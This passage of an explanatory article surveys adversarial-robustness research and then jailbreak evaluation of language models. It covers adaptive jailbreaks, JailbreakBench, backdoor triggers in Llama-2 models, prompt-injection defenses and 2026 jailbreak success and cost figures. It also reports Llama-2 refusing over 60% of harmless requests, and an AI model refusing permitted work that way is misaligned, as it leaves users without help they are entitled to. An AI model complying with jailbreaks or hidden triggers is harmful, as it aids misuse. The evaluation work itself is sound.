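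Lorenz and colleagues also tested AutoAttack with smaller limits, and some of those results weaken their case. With a limit of 1/255 on the 128-pixel ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack still fooled the network every time, and 47.33% of its images got past the image-based detector, compared with 41.33% for Carlini-Wagner. Other results support their case. The detector that used internal activations missed only 6.67% of the same AutoAttack images, and on CIFAR-10 at most 14.85% of AutoAttack's images got past the image-based detector at any limit.

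It is also unclear how far the results of an experiment on undefended networks apply to a ranking of defended ones. Tiny changes are enough to fool an undefended network, but fooling a robust model takes larger changes, which may be easier to detect whichever attack produced them.

The final version of the RobustBench paper came out about a month before the critique, so it doesn't directly answer the remaining objection, about realism, but it concedes part of the point. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small lp changes "necessary but not sufficient," and write that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real-world use. For example, an attacker might rotate an image or shift its colors, and an lp limit describes such changes poorly. They defend the fixed limits by arguing that a change within them shouldn't alter an image's true class. In the RobustBench FAQ, they add that lp robustness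 is also useful outside security, for example in making models easier to interpret.

A fixed limit can also make a model look robust because the attack happened to fail at that size of change. Scionis and colleagues tested this in 2026. They recommend testing a range of sizes, whereas RobustBench gives only one number per threat model.

### Training robust models

Croce also worked on making models more robust, and several of these projects dealt with limits of the leaderboard. One limit is that the leaderboard tests a single norm at a time. For example, a CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues (2020) had 65.6% robust accuracy against l-infinity changes but only 8.1% against l1 changes. Most earlier methods for training against l1, l2 and l-infinity together took two to three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

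Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, found that they could leave out l2. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, which has a flat decision boundary. If neither the allowed l1 changes nor the allowed l-infinity changes can cross that boundary, then no point on a straight line between two of those changes can cross it either. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity, this protects against every l2 change up to about 0.62, above the usual limit of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, so for them this is only a rule of thumb.

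Their method uses one of the two norms for each batch of training images, and more often picks the norm with the higher recent error. Three passes through the training data raised the Gowal model's robust accuracy against all three norms together from 8.1% to 51.2%, measured on 1,000 test images. Its l2 robustness rose from 66.9% to 78.2%, even though the fine-tuning didn't include any l2 attacks. But its l-infinity robustness fell by 11.3 points, so the model would rank much lower on the main leaderboard.

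During his internship at DeepMind, Croce looked for a way to adjust this balance after training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with one robust model and fine-tuned copies of it against other norms. They then averaged the parameters of these networks, which gives what researchers call a model soup. For two networks the formula is

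θ_soup = w · θ_∞ + (1 − w) · θ_1

where θ_∞ and θ_1 are the parameters of the l-infinity model and of its copy fine-tuned for l1. Lowering w from 1 to 0 gradually exchanges l-infinity robustness for l1 robustness, with no further training. On CIFAR-10, the best soup had a robust accuracy of 42.0% against all three norms together, while a model trained on all three at once reached 47.2%. Joint training is therefore better for someone who knows the threats in advance, but a soup is easier to adapt when they change.

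In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that much of the robustness on ImageNet came from the training recipe. A small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached a robust accuracy of 37.1% after basic adversarial training. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary images raised this to 41.6%. Adding heavy data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images, raised it to 46.5%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 48.6%. Heavy augmentation needed the pretrained starting point, since training failed when they tried it with a randomly initialized network.

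They also replaced the first layers of the network, which normally cut the image into separate patches, with small overlapping filters. With basic training, this made almost no difference to l-infinity robustness, but robust accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.2% for l2 changes and from 8.8% to 18.6% for l1 changes, neither of which the model had seen in training. With all the improvements combined, their best small model reached 50.2% robust accuracy and their best large one 56.3%, which was 5.8 and 2.8 points above earlier work. These models use images of 224 by 224 pixels, so adversarial training works on images much larger than those in CIFAR-10, though robust accuracy is lower than on CIFAR-10 even with half the l-infinity limit.

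The same three researchers then studied semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel instead of the whole image. An attacker has to change thousands of predictions at once, so a test designed for a single label doesn't carry over directly. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) covers both attacks and training for this task.

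Croce and his co-authors also applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Vision-language models such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the language model takes as input. A slight change to the image can alter what the language model writes. An earlier method, TeCoA, made the encoder more robust by training it to classify ImageNet pictures, but it tended to overfit, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025).

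FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. For each training image, an attack looks for a small change that moves the embedding as far as possible from the original CLIP's embedding. Training then pulls the changed image's embedding back toward the original. The new encoder stays close to the old one, so developers can swap it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. With an encoder trained against changes of up to 4/255, LLaVA withstood the attack the team tested and still gave high-quality answers.

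## Where a fixed test is not enough: test-time defenses and language models

RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimization loop each time they classify an image, because AutoAttack can't evaluate them reliably. That left open whether such defenses work. There was reason to hope they did, because a test-time defense can adapt to each input, while an ordinary model stays fixed after training, and similar methods had already helped models cope with natural problems such as blur and fog. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine of these defenses, six of them from the main programs of leading conferences.

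### Nine test-time defenses

Each of the nine defenses works in one of two ways. Input purification alters the image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. Yoon and colleagues, for example, add random noise to the image and then clean it up in ten steps with a second network. They do this ten times and average the classifier's outputs. Model adaptation instead adjusts the classifier's parameters or internal activations. Chen and colleagues, for example, add a correction at each layer to bring the activations closer to those that ordinary images produce.

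Both approaches can cause gradient masking, and three of the nine defenses were also partly random. The team therefore chose an attack for each defense separately and assumed that the attacker knew how the defense worked.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, except for Chen and colleagues, where the limit was 2/255. Their paper reported about 50%, but the table shows the 34.5% that Croce's team got when they repeated the original test on a model they had trained themselves.

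| Defense | Type | Inference time | Reported | Measured | Without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (2021) | Adaptation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu and colleagues (2021) | Purification | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues (2021) | Purification | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues (2021) | Purification | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
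| Alfarra and colleagues (2022) | Purification | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Yoon and colleagues (2021) | Purification | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian and colleagues (2021) | Purification | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | Adaptation | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Shi and colleagues (2020) | Purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers had overstated robustness. The first five defenses protected a classifier that was already robust, but none improved it and four made it slightly worse. Some of these losses are too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues' defense lowered one classifier's robustness by 2 points but made almost no difference to two others. The defense by Yoon and colleagues did add real robustness to a classifier that had none. But 33.7% is less than plain adversarial training had achieved years earlier, and unlike adversarial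 training, the defense makes classification 176 times slower.

### How an attack can return clean images

Careful researchers can get a wrong result even with a good tool, as happened with the defense by Kang and colleagues. They took an adversarially trained classifier and inserted a neural ODE block, designed to make small disturbances die out, before its last layers. The neural ODE entry on RobustBench is a larger version of this defense. Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the defended model. They also tried a transfer attack, in which they ran AutoAttack on the original classifier and tested the defended model on the resulting images. They reported a robust accuracy of 57.76%, about 4 points higher than for the classifier alone.

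The mistake was in the transfer attack. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, and also when the classifier already gets the image wrong. Croce and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images, and the original classifier withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of them. So at least 539 of the images passed to the defense were unmodified, and the defense got credit for classifying them correctly. The remaining attacks were weaker than they could have been. Once AutoAttack finds a wrong answer, it doesn't try to make the classifier more confident in it, so an image that barely fools the original classifier may not fool a slightly different one.

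Croce's team ran Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's gradient-based component, on all 1,000 images and tested the defense on every altered version, whether or not it had fooled the original classifier. Robust accuracy fell from 60.9% with the faulty transfer to 52.2%. For l2 changes, it fell from 66.8% to 58.2%, below the 59.1% for the classifier alone.

The same default setting affected two other papers. Mao and colleagues had reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack but 63.83% under the older Carlini-Wagner attack. AutoAttack combines several attacks and many restarts, so it should have been the stronger attack, and the higher accuracy under it was a sign that something was wrong with the test.

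Other teams made different mistakes. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack on their defense was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. But an attack using a rough approximation of the gradient lowered robust accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and Auto-PGD lowered it to 5.6%. Alfarra and colleagues' defense makes the classifier more confident in whichever label it already predicts. This can't change the prediction, so it only makes the scores and gradients less informative. Croce's team used an attack that relies only on the final label, and it worked equally well with and without the defense.

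The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, and the team wrote that they could not offer a standard protocol. They gave recommendations instead:

- Transfer attacks from the underlying classifier and from other models, and include the altered images that didn't fool them.
- Use black-box attacks, such as Square Attack, to check that the defense improves on the classifier it protects.
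- Attack the full defense through its gradients. Where these fail, approximate them, and average over several runs if the defense is random.
- Design an attack for the particular defense, and be suspicious if it does worse than a generic one.

They also asked researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. Despite the results, they considered test-time defenses a promising direction and wrote that their findings "do not challenge the whole idea." Their best argument is that a defense's extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more, though none of the nine defenses had shown this.

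### Attacks fitted to each language model

The same problem came up with language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) fitted their attacks to what they knew about each model. They used 50 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The attacks succeeded on all 50 requests for most of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 96% for GPT-4 Turbo. Adversarial training against an earlier automated attack didn't protect one model, R2D2, from the new ones. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

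The more lasting part of the paper is its argument about testing. Models had different weaknesses, some of which came from the interface a company provided, and no single method worked well on every model. In EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024), Andriushchenko explains that reusing existing attacks "generally leads to a significant overestimation of robustness." Google used the findings when it evaluated Gemini 1.5.

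The success rates in the 2024 paper aren't always comparable with earlier ones, because some of the earlier studies used other requests or other judges. A cleaner comparison comes from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark that Croce helped to build. They ran four attacks on the same 100 requests with the same judge:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
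|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular handwritten prompt | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, which uses a second language model | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG, which uses gradients | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Someone who had tried only the first three attacks would have concluded that Llama-2 was almost immune. The ranking of the models also depends on the attack, since Llama-2 looks safer than GPT-4 under PAIR but less safe under the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

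### Deciding what counts as a success

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, but with a language model, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and noted multiple false positives on Claude 2.1, meaning that GPT-4 counted answers as jailbreaks when they weren't. A weak attack can make the measured success rate too low, and a lenient judge can make it too high. An attacker who keeps trying until the judge labels an answer a jailbreak will also count some of the judge's mistakes as successes.

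Chao and colleagues measured how often six automatic judges matched the majority view of three experts. The experts labeled 200 answers to jailbreak attempts, agreeing with one another about 95% of the time, and the team added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. A simple rule that searches for certain strings of text matched the experts' majority in 56.0% of cases and labeled 64.2% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched it in 90.3% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 10.0%, and Llama-3-70B in 90.7%, with a false-positive rate of 11.6%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. They deliberately made the sample harder to judge than usual. Flat refusals are easier to recognize, which is why several attacks in the table could score exactly 0%.

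The benchmark also fixes most other parts of the test. It has 100 harmful requests, about half of them new, in ten categories. It also limits what attackers may do. For example, they can't change the developer's standing instructions to the model. Researchers who submit an attack share the prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts so others can check them. They may not use the official judge while developing the attack, which makes it harder to exploit the judge's errors.

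Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%, so overcaution may explain some of Llama-2's resistance to the weaker attacks.

Unlike AutoAttack, JailbreakBench fixes only the requests and the scoring. Chao and colleagues deliberately let researchers use any attack within the rules. This fits the call for adaptive attacks, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare, because a low success rate may only mean that nobody has tried very hard.

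The benchmark's own first test of defenses has this weakness. The team took prompts that had worked on undefended models and replayed them against the same models with a defense added, without adapting the prompts to the defense. A defense called Erase-and-Check reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama-2 from 90% to 25%. Chao and colleagues noted that replaying prompts is possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and that better attacks might succeed more often.

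### Hidden triggers and computer-use agents

A model can also pass every ordinary test because its weakness is hidden. Someone who tampers with the training data can insert a backdoor, a secret string that makes the model comply with any harmful request. Without the string, the model refuses as usual. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find such strings, held at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organizers, from ETH Zurich, trained five copies of Llama-2, each with a different backdoor. Contestants received the models, most of the training data and another model that rated how safe an answer was.

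The contest drew 12 valid entries. Croce, Andriushchenko and Flammarion won with a total safety score of −33.4, where lower means more harmful. The score was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers, so their strings were nearly as effective as the real ones. For one of the five models, their string was more effective than the real trigger, even though the two shared no tokens (the word pieces that a model processes).

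This method has a serious limitation for checking real models. The two best teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model. Tokens in a trigger had shifted more than others during training. Rando and colleagues note that someone inspecting a single suspicious model is unlikely to have related models to compare it with.

Croce has since worked on agents that operate a computer for a user, and lists *OS-Harm*, a benchmark for the safety of such agents, as accepted at NeurIPS in 2025.

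### Whether defenses hold up now

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most direct follow-up to the argument for adaptive attacks. They retested 12 published defenses, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks that took the defense into account succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defenses that rely on careful wording of the model's instructions, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

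Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defenses worse than the testing of image defenses was a decade earlier. They also explain that an equivalent of AutoAttack is hard to build for text because the attacker has to choose among separate words, small changes in wording have unpredictable effects, and gradient methods are unreliable. A program that needs little compute finds adversarial images far better than any person could, but skilled people still regularly beat automated attacks on language models. The team held a contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced. A thorough test therefore needs human attackers, who are expensive and differ in skill, so two teams testing the same model may get different results.

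Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defense could be broken at all. Other evaluators now measure how much effort it takes, which shows progress that a yes-or-no result would miss. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system the institute had tested. But for certain models and topics, experts needed more and more time to find them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports from the institute's work that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the gains to companies' engineering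 work on safeguards.

In 2026, companies still differed widely in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in July, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. The evidence that the first two models are secure is weaker than the evidence that the other two are vulnerable, because a better-funded or more inventive attacker might still get through.

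More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that collects new attacks through public contests. In its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, single attempts succeeded 1.4% and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

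These rates are far below those of 2024, but they are per attempt, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 230 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and skill matters a great deal, since only about a quarter of the contestants broke any model.

Standardized tests are also returning. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Like JailbreakBench, it includes harmless requests, so that models aren't rewarded for refusing everything. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a way to grade how serious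 a jailbreak is. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the grade would depend on what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

A fixed test can still expose a weak model. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (2026) gives attack success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested, even for attackers with little skill. They didn't need an adaptive attack, because a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged.
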